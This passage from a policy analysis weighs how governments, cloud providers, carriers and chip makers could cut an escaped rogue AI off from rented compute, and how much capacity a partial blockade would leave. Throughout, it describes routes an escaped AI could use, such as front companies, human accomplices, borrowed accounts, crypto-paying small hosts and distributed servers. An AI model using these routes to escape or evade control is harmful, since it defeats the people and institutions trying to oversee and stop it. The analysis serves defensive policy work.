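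The proposal is inconsistent about when providers must comply. According to the explanatory text, a decision takes effect 30 days after publication, but the rule text imposes the measure immediately and gives providers at least 180 days to comply. The 2021 order also contains a 180-day delay, but it runs only once, from the date of the final rules. BIS seems to have turned that single grace period into a delay for every decision. Such a delay would defeat the measure's purpose in an emergency, but BIS could easily correct it in a final rule.

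A harder problem is that special measures apply to foreign persons. The order defines a person as an individual or an entity, such as a company or association, and the proposal defines an individual as a natural person, so an AI doesn't qualify. The Secretary could name a foreign human helper or front company, but would have to repeat the process if the AI found another. Restricting a whole country would cover every helper and front company there, but would also shut out all its other customers.

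Sanctions might work faster, because they take effect as soon as the US Treasury lists someone. Executive Order 13694 of 2015, which the 2021 order builds on, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks, and American companies generally can't provide services to anyone listed. Several companies and groups that commented on the 2021 order urged BIS to borrow from existing powers such as these. But the Treasury also has to name a person or organisation, and a cloud company can't tell from a listing which of its accounts that person is using.

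### Objections about cost, privacy and evasion

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for views in September 2021. Most of the commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. BIS later estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS was unsure how many firms the rules would affect.

At the top of that range, the average is about $93,000 per firm:

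$171.7 million ÷ 1,837 firms = $93,500

This would be a heavy burden for a small host. A host with 64 H100s, all rented out at $1.70 an hour, takes in about $950,000 a year, so compliance would cost it a tenth of its revenue. At the bottom of BIS's range, the average cost per firm is about $11,000, or a little over 1% of that revenue.

BIS may have underestimated the cost to the largest cloud providers. It assumed that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need checking, and that each check takes about 20 minutes and costs about $39. A provider with a million new foreign customers a year would pay $39 million at that rate, unless it automated the work.

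To reduce the burden, BIS offered to let a reseller adopt its supplier's identity programme. A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity rules if it ran an approved programme against abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, saying they would weaken the order.

The exemption might be more useful for a blockade than the main rule. An exempt provider would have to watch its accounts for suspicious activity and respond to it, for example by suspending an account or calling the police. An AI can hide behind a real person's identity, but it may find it harder to disguise what it does. BIS would also look favourably on firms that joined a consortium to share warning signs and help smaller providers detect them. A consortium would also let the organisers of a blockade reach many providers at once.

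The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track users. Other commenters wanted any rules to comply with European and Californian data-protection law. BIS replied that those laws either did not protect the information or had exceptions that applied. BIS also left out national identification numbers, which the order had listed among the records to keep, and told providers to limit which employees could see the data.

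These replies would be less convincing if a government extended the checks to its own citizens, as a blockade would probably require. Millions of ordinary customers would have to prove their identities so that providers could find a handful of accounts.

Some commenters thought that the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. BIS did not answer this directly, but it let providers adapt their checks to the risk. The objection applies at least as strongly to an AI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a bystander's account. Still, a check makes it harder to open new accounts quickly and leaves records that investigators can follow.

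Commenters also predicted that special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud providers outside the United States. BIS replied only that it had tried to minimise the costs to American businesses. The 2021 order already required the Secretary to consider any competitive harm to American providers when choosing a measure. Losing customers would also weaken a blockade, because each one that moved abroad would help build up providers outside American authority.

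### What researchers have proposed

In a 2023 paper, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in which the US government and the providers would agree on a compute threshold and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones. The government would need expert staff to run the scheme, and it would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers could not switch to providers there.

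Heim and colleagues broadened this in 2024 by describing four roles for a compute provider:

- A **securer** protects AI systems and data centres from theft and attack.
- A **record keeper** stores information about who uses how much compute and makes it available to the authorities.
- A **verifier** checks whether customers are doing what they claim.
- An **enforcer** restricts or ends access for customers who break the rules.

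A blockade is mainly enforcement, but it also depends on record keeping, security and verification. Investigators need records to trace the accounts an AI has used. Without good security, an AI that loses its accounts can break into the same provider's machines. Verification is the least dependable part, because providers can't easily see what a customer is running.

Both designs would exempt small rentals, and lowering the threshold to two chips would bring in most of the market. It would suit a blockade better to keep routine checks for large customers and require every provider, however small, to act on a specific warning. Providers would then have to investigate small customers only after such a warning.

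### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

The exceptions depended first on the destination. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based there could buy chips for use in those countries largely without limits. The bottom tier was countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, where buyers could expect a refusal. All other countries, including India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier.

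Each middle-tier country had a cap for the years 2025 to 2027. The rule measured chips by total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, and the cap was 790 million:

790 million ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

Data-centre operators could apply for two kinds of authorisation to avoid the country caps. A company based in the top tier could get a universal authorisation to build in both the top and middle tiers. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, and an American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in the middle tier could get a national authorisation, which let it install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.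 Both had to meet security standards and report to the US government.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A buyer outside the bottom tier could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year:

26.9 million ÷ 15,832 = about 1,700 H100s

This exemption spared universities and small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it also covered the small hosts that would be hardest to bring into a blockade. A host that bought its full allowance in one year could run 850 copies of a model that needs two H100s per copy, and could buy the same amount again the next year.

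The rule would have helped a blockade indirectly, by keeping most large clusters in countries that cooperate with the United States and giving the government regular reports on what the authorised operators had. But it mostly limited where chips could go, so an operator could have complied and still rented a few machines to an escaped AI.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule's requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 brief from an AI policy think tank, still describes the rule as unenforced since the government announced that it would replace it. At the time of the announcement, the department also warned cloud companies that they could need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence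 in China or another embargoed country.

### Treating rental as a kind of export

BIS has said in several advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services, so a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's computing capacity by about 60%. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of China's total, well above the one-fifth that ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026.

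The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate network access to controlled technology as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators had already introduced their own version, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

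The two versions differ in whom and what they cover:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | People and organisations in or under the authority of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Technology | Anything under US export law | Items on the Commerce Department's control list, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Services | Any network connection | Rental of raw computing infrastructure only |

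The House-passed text applies when the Commerce Secretary finds that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It sets no minimum number of chips, so BIS could regulate even a small rental. IAPS recommends extending the Senate version to managed platforms, on which the provider runs more of the software, because customers can train models on those too. An escaped AI could also run its own weights on such a platform, so the gap matters for a blockade.

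Neither version fits an escaped AI well, because both depend on finding a foreign person behind the access. The House text also requires that person to be in a different place from the chip. An AI copy that runs in a data centre and manages its account from the same machine arguably isn't accessing the chip remotely.

The Act might help a blockade mainly because the powers it extends can be used quickly. BIS can already tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without writing a new rule. IAPS describes one from the Commerce Secretary that required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access to both models. If the Act became law, BIS might be able to send similar letters to cloud companies about a suspected front for an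 escaped AI. It would still have to write to the right companies, and the front would have to be foreign.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had not passed the Senate by mid-November 2026, when ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relayed a report that Nvidia was discussing the bill's risks with customers. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed. Of the three, the Chip Security Act would probably help a blockade most. Senator Elizabeth Warren described its aim as tagging exported chips so that the government can tell which country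 they are in. That would improve the count of chips by country but would not show who was renting them.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. It would not require providers to report anything or to close accounts.

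On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS issued an interim final rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips, including through data centres in third countries, ABP Live reports. The restrictions on remote access take effect in February 2027. BIS can restrict some remote use without a new law by making limits on it a condition of exporting the chips. But those conditions would apply only to chips that still need a licence or an exemption, and they would do little about machines that a provider already has.

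Nvidia has added its own restriction, telling customers that it would not sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The article also reports JPMorgan's view that enforcing the Remote Access Security Act could require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences. This would extend identity checks to many providers outside the United States, whereas the 2024 proposal could have reached foreign providers only if they resold American cloud services. But a provider screening for Chinese customers could still miss an AI behind a Malaysian or American company.

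### The EU, the UK and China

European law treats cloud providers mainly as something to protect. The NIS2 directive covers cloud and data-centre companies with at least 50 employees, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. These companies must manage their security risks and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. The authorities could therefore learn of an AI break-in quickly, but the directive doesn't require providers to know who their customers are, and it leaves out most small hosts.

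The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that develop, sell or use AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer then has extra obligations, but a company that only rented out the chips does not. The Digital Services Act applies to companies that host data, and it governs how national authorities order them to act against illegal content. A court might treat a running AI model that is attacking other computers as illegal content, but the law was meant for material such as hate speech and counterfeit goods.

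Britain's rules resemble the European ones. The Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require cloud companies above a similar size to manage security risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the regime to most data centres of at least 1 megawatt, though a smaller host could still have several hundred H100e. The bill would also let ministers direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security. That power could plausibly cover closing an account, and it doesn't depend on the customer being foreign.

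China's identity rules go furthest. Its Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires internet companies to verify customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. The Cybersecurity Law requires real names for several kinds of online service and obliges network operators to assist the police and security agencies. These duties apply to both Chinese and foreign customers, regardless of how much computing they use. But they come with state surveillance that democratic countries would be unlikely to accept, and customers could still get through with a stolen or borrowed identity. Chinese clouds have only about 6% of the world's rentable accelerators.

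### Two chips and a front company

Suppose an escaped AI gets a human accomplice to set up a company, which rents two H100s from a provider in the same country. The table shows how each measure would affect the company's account.

| Measure | Covers a two-chip rental? | Covers a domestic customer? | Lets officials order closure? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US identity checks (2024 proposal) | Yes | Details recorded but not verified | No | Apparently never finalised |
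| US special measures | Yes | No | Yes, but possibly after 180 days | Order in force, rules apparently never finalised |
| US training-run reports | No | No | No | Legal basis revoked in 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No | No | No | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, if BIS chooses | No | Probably, by requiring a licence | Passed the House only |
| EU's NIS2 directive | No duty to check customers | No duty to check customers | Not designed for it | In force |
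| UK bill, as introduced | Yes, if the provider is large enough | Yes | Plausibly | Introduced in November 2025 |
| China's identity and security laws | Yes | Yes | Probably | In force |

None of the American measures cover domestic customers, because Congress and successive presidents designed them to counter foreign adversaries. Extending identity checks to Americans would close part of this gap but would also raise the privacy objection in its strongest form.

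An emergency power could avoid much of that burden by targeting accounts instead of people. Once investigators had linked an account to an escaped AI, officials could order the provider to suspend the account, regardless of who opened it. The provider would not have to collect identity documents from anyone else. The order would need to cover resellers and foreign subsidiaries and take effect within hours, and customers suspended by mistake would need a quick way to appeal.

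Without such a power, officials would mostly have to ask providers to cooperate. Cloud contracts usually let a provider suspend a customer whose account is attacking other computers, so a willing provider could act on a credible warning without a new law. But the contracts don't require providers to act, and an AI that paid its bills and attacked no one might not have broken the terms.

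## Would the last providers cooperate, and could fewer parties stand in for them?

Large clouds would have little reason to stay out of a compute blockade, but the smallest hosts would have the most to gain by staying out and often the least to lose. No smaller group of companies could fully stand in for these hosts. Network carriers and data-centre landlords could act within hours, but they would also cut off a host's other customers. Chip makers are few, but they can't switch off chips they have already sold.

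### What the last seller could earn

When hundreds of cloud providers offer the same GPU, a provider that charges four times the going rate loses the customer. But if most of the others have refused to serve that customer, the provider can charge as much as the customer can afford.

Suppose a copy of a rogue AI runs on two H100s and earns $20 an hour. It could pay up to $10 an hour for each chip, compared with the contract price of $2.35 in March 2026. A host that rented it 64 H100s at the higher price would earn this much extra each month:

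64 × ($10 − $2.35) × 720 hours = $352,512

That is more than three times what the same machines would normally bring in. But it would be only about 0.03% of a month's revenue for CoreWeave, which took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that is hardly enough to justify a scandal.

A small host would weigh the extra income against the risk of being caught. If being caught would cost it a year's normal revenue, about $1.3 million, it would do better to refuse only if the chance of being caught were above about 27% a month. The $20 figure is invented, and a less productive AI would be less tempting.

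The host could charge this much only near the end of the process. At 95% coverage, hundreds of small firms might still be outside the blockade and competing with each other, so an AI that wanted a few dozen chips would pay close to the normal price. The host would also have to know who its customer was. An AI behind a front company would pay the listed rate, and some of the last providers would be serving it without realising.

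A government could reduce the temptation by renting the idle machines itself. In the central estimate, the long tail had about 100,000 H100e free within a month, and renting them all at $2.35 per H100e-hour would cost about $170 million a month. The real bill would probably be higher, because hosts could raise their prices and offer machines they would otherwise have kept for themselves.

### What a holdout would risk

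Small hosts face little legal risk at present, since no American or European legal power seems designed for a blockade. Even the US rule of November 2026 on remote access requires a licence only if an overseas data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the AI Diffusion Rule used the same units, the limit is about 760 H100s.

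Suppliers have more leverage over providers. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. A list made then would include the large tenants but miss someone who rented two chips the following year. Still, a neocloud that depends on the next delivery has good reason to do what Nvidia asks.

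On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, said that if promising to use the tool helped get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

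The US government has used the same kind of pressure. In November 2025 it approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips (about 87,500 H100e) each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). That is far more compute than either company could hope to earn by sheltering an AI.

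Lenders can also apply pressure, because loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey the law and avoid sanctioned customers. But a host with second-hand servers and no debts doesn't need Nvidia or a bank to approve its next expansion. Suppliers and lenders therefore have the least influence over these hosts, to whom the extra income would matter most.

Fear of a rogue AI might persuade some of these hosts to cooperate, but it may not be enough, because a host that rents to the AI keeps all of the rent while the danger is spread over everyone. The host also takes on some risk of its own, since an AI that breaks into computers might start with the host's. Hosts would also have to believe the warning, and after the July break-in some security specialists blamed negligence at OpenAI more than the agents.

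A legal duty on every provider would help because a firm that refused a customer would no longer lose the business to a law-abiding rival. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must refuse boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which follow internationally coordinated rules against money laundering. Both industries had years to set up their systems, and most banks and airlines already needed a licence to operate, whereas anyone with a spare GPU can list it for rent.

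### Earlier cut-offs

In November 2008, two network carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. The carriers acted within about a day of Brian Krebs of the Washington Post showing them evidence of what McColo was hosting. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters almost at once, but by Google's count it was back at its old level about four months later.

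A few days after the disconnection, McColo regained a connection for several hours through another carrier. The carrier apparently hadn't known whom it was serving, and cut McColo off when it found out. By then, spammers had used the connection to move control of one of their networks elsewhere, so one carrier had undone part of the work of the others.

A blockade would stop an AI's copies running on rented machines, because the provider would shut those machines down. The McColo disconnection left the hijacked computers that sent the spam running, since they belonged to people all over the world, and they needed only new instructions to resume. But McColo was notorious and its carriers had few innocent customers to worry about, whereas nearly all the tenants of an ordinary GPU cloud would be legitimate.

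Levchenko and colleagues studied which of the services behind spam would be hardest to replace in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They followed three months of spam to the websites it advertised, identified the companies that registered and hosted those sites, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. Spammers could switch hosts and domain registrars quickly and cheaply, but a seller that lost its bank needed time to arrange a new one, and just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software in the study.

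The comparison with compute is imperfect because spammers were sellers and a rogue AI would be a buyer. The spammers' customers wanted to pay by card, so the spammers needed a bank to process the payments. An AI could pay in any way a host accepts, including cryptocurrency. In the GPU market, the hosts are the sellers who need such a bank, so card companies and banks could threaten to drop hosts that ignored a warning. The threat would work on hosts with many ordinary customers, but much less well on those that take only cryptocurrency. Nobody appears to have repeated the study for GPU rental, so the number of banks involved is unknown.

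Sanctions against criminal hosting companies are a closer match, because governments aimed them at providers that had refused to cooperate. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers for serving the ransomware group LockBit. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July, and all three countries sanctioned Media Land, also Russian, in November.

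The sanctions came slowly and did not necessarily close the businesses. Some of the evidence against Zservers came from a 2022 police search in Canada. In November 2025 the US Treasury also sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, which it accused of taking over Aeza's operations after the July announcement. These hosts sold protection from the police, rented out cheap ordinary servers and were based in a country unlikely to enforce American sanctions. A GPU host has more to lose, since its accelerators are expensive and hard to replace and most of its customers would leave if it were sanctioned. The threat of sanctions would probably be enough to make most GPU hosts cooperate, but a few under a protective government could ignore it.

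### Who stands behind the host

Every host depends on other companies, some of which could act if the host refused to cooperate. The times below are judgements, though the McColo case is a precedent for how fast carriers can act.

| Supplier | What it could cut off | How quickly | Cost to innocent tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips, support and software updates | Months | Gradual, as the host's hardware ages |
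| Server makers | New servers, spare parts and repairs | Weeks to months | Gradual, as machines break down |
| Data-centre landlords | Power to the host's racks | Hours, if the contract or a court allows it | All the host's customers in that building |
| Network carriers | The host's internet connection | Hours, or longer if it has several carriers | All the host's customers at the affected sites |

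Server makers add little to what chip makers can do. A host can run for months without a new server or a repair, and it can buy used machines from someone else.

Landlords are not an especially small group. Nanos and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data-centre sites. One landlord may own many of these, but other sites belong to the cloud providers themselves, such as former cryptocurrency miners that already had buildings. People who rent out gaming cards from home have no data-centre landlord for a blockade's organisers to approach.

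Carriers are easier to identify, because any host that sells over the internet must connect to one. Disconnection doesn't stop a copy from running, but the copy can no longer earn money, pay its rent or send its weights to another machine. But neither a carrier nor a landlord can usually single out one cloud account. An average long-tail provider in the central estimate has about 5,500 H100e. If an AI had rented two H100e from such a provider and the carrier disconnected it, the rest of the provider's capacity would go offline too.

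Both would therefore be more useful as threats. A carrier could give the host an hour to close the account, and most hosts would comply. The host's other customers would be at risk only if it refused. The carrier would still need solid evidence and probably legal protection, since a mistaken disconnection could ruin a small company.

### What chip location checks would add

Chip makers are by far the most concentrated group, but they have little control over a chip once they have sold it. Some lawmakers want to require them to keep track of where their chips are after the sale.

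One way to do this is to have a server at a known location send a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be at most, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add this by updating the chips' built-in software, and fewer than 500 reference servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

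*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, let alone customers in the same building.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 6.8 million GPUs of its two main recent generations outside China by October 2025, so the tool covers about 1.5% of that number and a smaller share of today's total. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed identity reports that work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes the H100, which more than half of the operators in viabandwidth's directory offer. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement and disclosed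 no penalty for neoclouds that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law if Congress passes it as part of the annual defence bill. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, as Eastland points out.

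The fullest version available is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June, and the final text may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. A location check, regular inspections or signed statements from a reliable company would each count. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. The record would help a blockade's organisers find hosts abroad, though "end user" may mean the company that runs the data centre and not its customers.

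The amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States, which has about two-thirds of the world's AI capacity, or to chips that makers don't design or market for AI data centres, such as gaming cards. It also says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch. Even if the Act passed in this form, a chip maker could learn that one of its chips was in a suspect building and still have no way to turn it off.

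Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, plans to go further by proposing a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track its…"). If the issuer could withdraw the licence, very few organisations would be needed to stop chips anywhere, including at hosts that refused to take part.

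Such a system would take years to have much effect, because existing chips might not support it. An attack on the system, or misuse of it, could also shut down much of the world's AI computing, and governments that bought chips to gain independence would probably object. The industry has resisted even location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him privately they could meet the requirements, though they never put that in writing.

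### Nominal and real coverage

The coverage figures so far are nominal, because they assume that every member's refusal works. They can overstate real coverage, which is the share of rentable capacity on which a refusal would take effect. A provider might miss the warning over a weekend, close the wrong account or forget to tell a subsidiary. Tests by Nanos and colleagues also suggest that a willing provider with weak security may not control its own machines.

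Small failures matter most when nominal coverage is high. Suppose members hold 95% of the 8 million rentable H100e, and refusals work on 98% of what they hold:

95% × 98% = 93.1%

The capacity outside the blockade rises by more than a third, from 400,000 to 552,000 H100e, although no member has left. Recruiting a few dozen more small hosts might add less than fixing such failures at the largest clouds. The organisers could measure part of the gap in advance by asking each member, without notice, to find and close a test account.

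## Is what a partial blockade leaves enough for a rogue AI?

A blockade covering 99% of the world's rentable accelerators would still leave a rogue AI enough to keep running. One copy of a large, freely downloadable model needs about eight chips, and in the central estimate a newcomer could rent about 8,000 H100e from the providers outside the blockade.

The blockade would do more to limit how many agents the AI could run. Without it, a newcomer could rent enough GPUs to run about a million agents, compared with about 50,000 at 99% coverage. Training a better model would be harder still, because it takes thousands of chips in one place. But most of these limits would matter only to a rich AI, since a poor one would run out of money first.

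### Running one copy

The number of chips a model needs depends first on how much memory its weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models. The weights would take up 800 gigabytes if DeepSeek stored them all at 4 bits each, but it stores some at 8 bits. The GPU cloud Spheron reports that a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and holds the weights with about 250 to spare, so they take up roughly 880 gigabytes.

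That server counts as 8 H100e. The weights alone would fill 11 H100s, which have less memory, so the AI would have to rent two eight-chip servers. Lambda's stated minimum is a server with eight of the newer B200s, or about 20 H100e.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger. Hyperstack, another GPU cloud, measured the model's weights at 1,561 gigabytes and ran one copy on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it efficiently. An AI could ignore that advice if it only wanted to survive, but not if it wanted to run as many agents as possible for its money.

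The companies with the most capable models don't publish the models' sizes. If an escaped model had 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each, which is a guess, it would take up 5,000 gigabytes, the memory of 63 H100s. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, on a single A100, the generation before the H100. One copy of a useful model therefore needs between one chip and a few dozen.

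### Running thousands of agents

One copy of the model can serve many agents at once. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word), but they can use the same read for many requests. The number of agents then depends mainly on how much memory is left after loading the weights to hold each agent's context, the text it is working with.

Nvidia's notes on a second version of V4 Pro say that the GPUs have room for about 3.1 million tokens of context. The notes describe a typical agent workload of 64,000 tokens:

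3.1 million ÷ 64,000 = 48 agents

With a million tokens of context each, only three agents would fit.

Speed gives a second estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second from each B200 when every user receives 50 a second. That is 32 users per chip, or 256 per eight-chip server. However, the test used short chats, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and agents usually need more context. If the 1,599 also includes input tokens, each user accounts for 450 tokens a second and a server can handle only 28 users.

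The calculations below assume that each server with eight H200s can run 48 agents. Running 10,000 agents would then take 209 servers, or about 1,700 H100e. Better software could quickly reduce the number of servers needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that having a small model draft text for the large one to check tripled the speed for each user, from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips.

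### Training a better model

Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training data. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on at least 32 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion = 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just below the EU's threshold for models with systemic risks. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other. If each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a fifth of its peak, the run takes 6.5 million chip-hours:

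9.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 6.5 million

Finishing the training run in three months would take about 3,000 H100s, not counting failed experiments and data preparation. The resulting model would only match one the AI could already download for free. A run ten times as large would need 30,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 114,000 H100s running for three months.

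Training a large model also requires the chips to be close together, because they constantly exchange results. An AI with 400 servers spread across 100 small hosts could run thousands of agents but would struggle to train a large model. Researchers are working on ways to train across distant sites, which would reduce this problem.

An AI could make smaller improvements with much less compute by fine-tuning its model (training it further on a small amount of data) or giving its agents better tools. Fine-tuning V4 Pro on a billion tokens would take only about 200 H100-hours, although the model needs several times as much memory during full training as when running. No realistic level of coverage would prevent these improvements.

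### What each level would cost

A rogue AI would probably pay more than the usual contract price for an H100, since it would be a small customer and would want chips with more memory. The table assumes $5 an hour for an H200, which is between the autumn 2026 prices of the H100 ($3.53) and the B300 ($7.19). At that price, a server costs $28,800 a month. The first row instead uses the $5 to $8 an hour reported for that model's two H100s.

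| Goal | H100e needed | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $3,600–5,800 |
| One copy of V4 Pro, serving up to 48 agents | 8 | $29,000 |
| 1,000 agents | 170 | $600,000 |
| 10,000 agents | 1,700 | $6 million |
| 100,000 agents | 16,700 | $60 million |
| Repeating V4 Pro's main training run in three months | 3,000 | $11 million |
| A run ten times as large in three months | 30,000 | $110 million |

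Renting chips for training looks cheap compared with renting them to run 100,000 agents. But few providers have 3,000 connected chips available at any price, and those that do would want to know who the customer was.

### What a blockade would leave

The supply available outside a blockade is a product of four numbers:

world stock × rentable share × (1 − coverage) × obtainable share

With the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, half of them rentable, 95% coverage and a tenth of the remainder free, the result is:

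16 million × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 40,000 H100e

That is 5,000 eight-chip servers. Starting from all 20 million H100e sold, whether or not they were running, gives 50,000 H100e, or 6,250 servers.

The obtainable share is the weakest of the four numbers. The table below uses the earlier assumptions about how much capacity is free within a month in tight, central and slack markets: 2%, 10% and 20% for the long tail, and 0.5%, 2% and 5% for larger providers. At 80% coverage, larger providers hold about 600,000 of the 1.6 million H100e outside the blockade. At 95% and 99% coverage, the table assumes that all the capacity outside the blockade belongs to the long tail.

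| Coverage | Obtainable H100e, tight market | Central | Slack market | Agents, central | Monthly rent for all of it, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 180,000 | 400,000 | 1.1 million | $650 million |
| 80% | 23,000 | 112,000 | 230,000 | 670,000 | $400 million |
| 95% | 8,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 | $144 million |
| 99% | 1,600 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 48,000 | $29 million |

In the central case, a blockade covering 80% of rentable capacity removes only 38% of what a newcomer could get, because most of the large providers' chips are already under contract. Covering 95% removes 78%, and covering 99% removes 96%. A blockade of the ten or so largest firms would therefore restrict new accounts much less than its coverage suggests, though those firms could still close any accounts the AI already had with them.

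How tight the market is matters about as much as recruiting more providers. A blockade with 80% coverage in a tight market leaves a rogue AI less GPU capacity than one with 95% coverage in the central case. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply in 2026, so their demand for chips may have limited a rogue AI's options more than any existing policy did.

The table's figures could be too high for several reasons. Much of the long tail consists of single machines, old GPUs and gaming cards, which can't hold V4 Pro. The AI might have to run a smaller model on them, which would make its agents less capable. It would also have to deal with hundreds of hosts, each of which might become suspicious or be unreliable.

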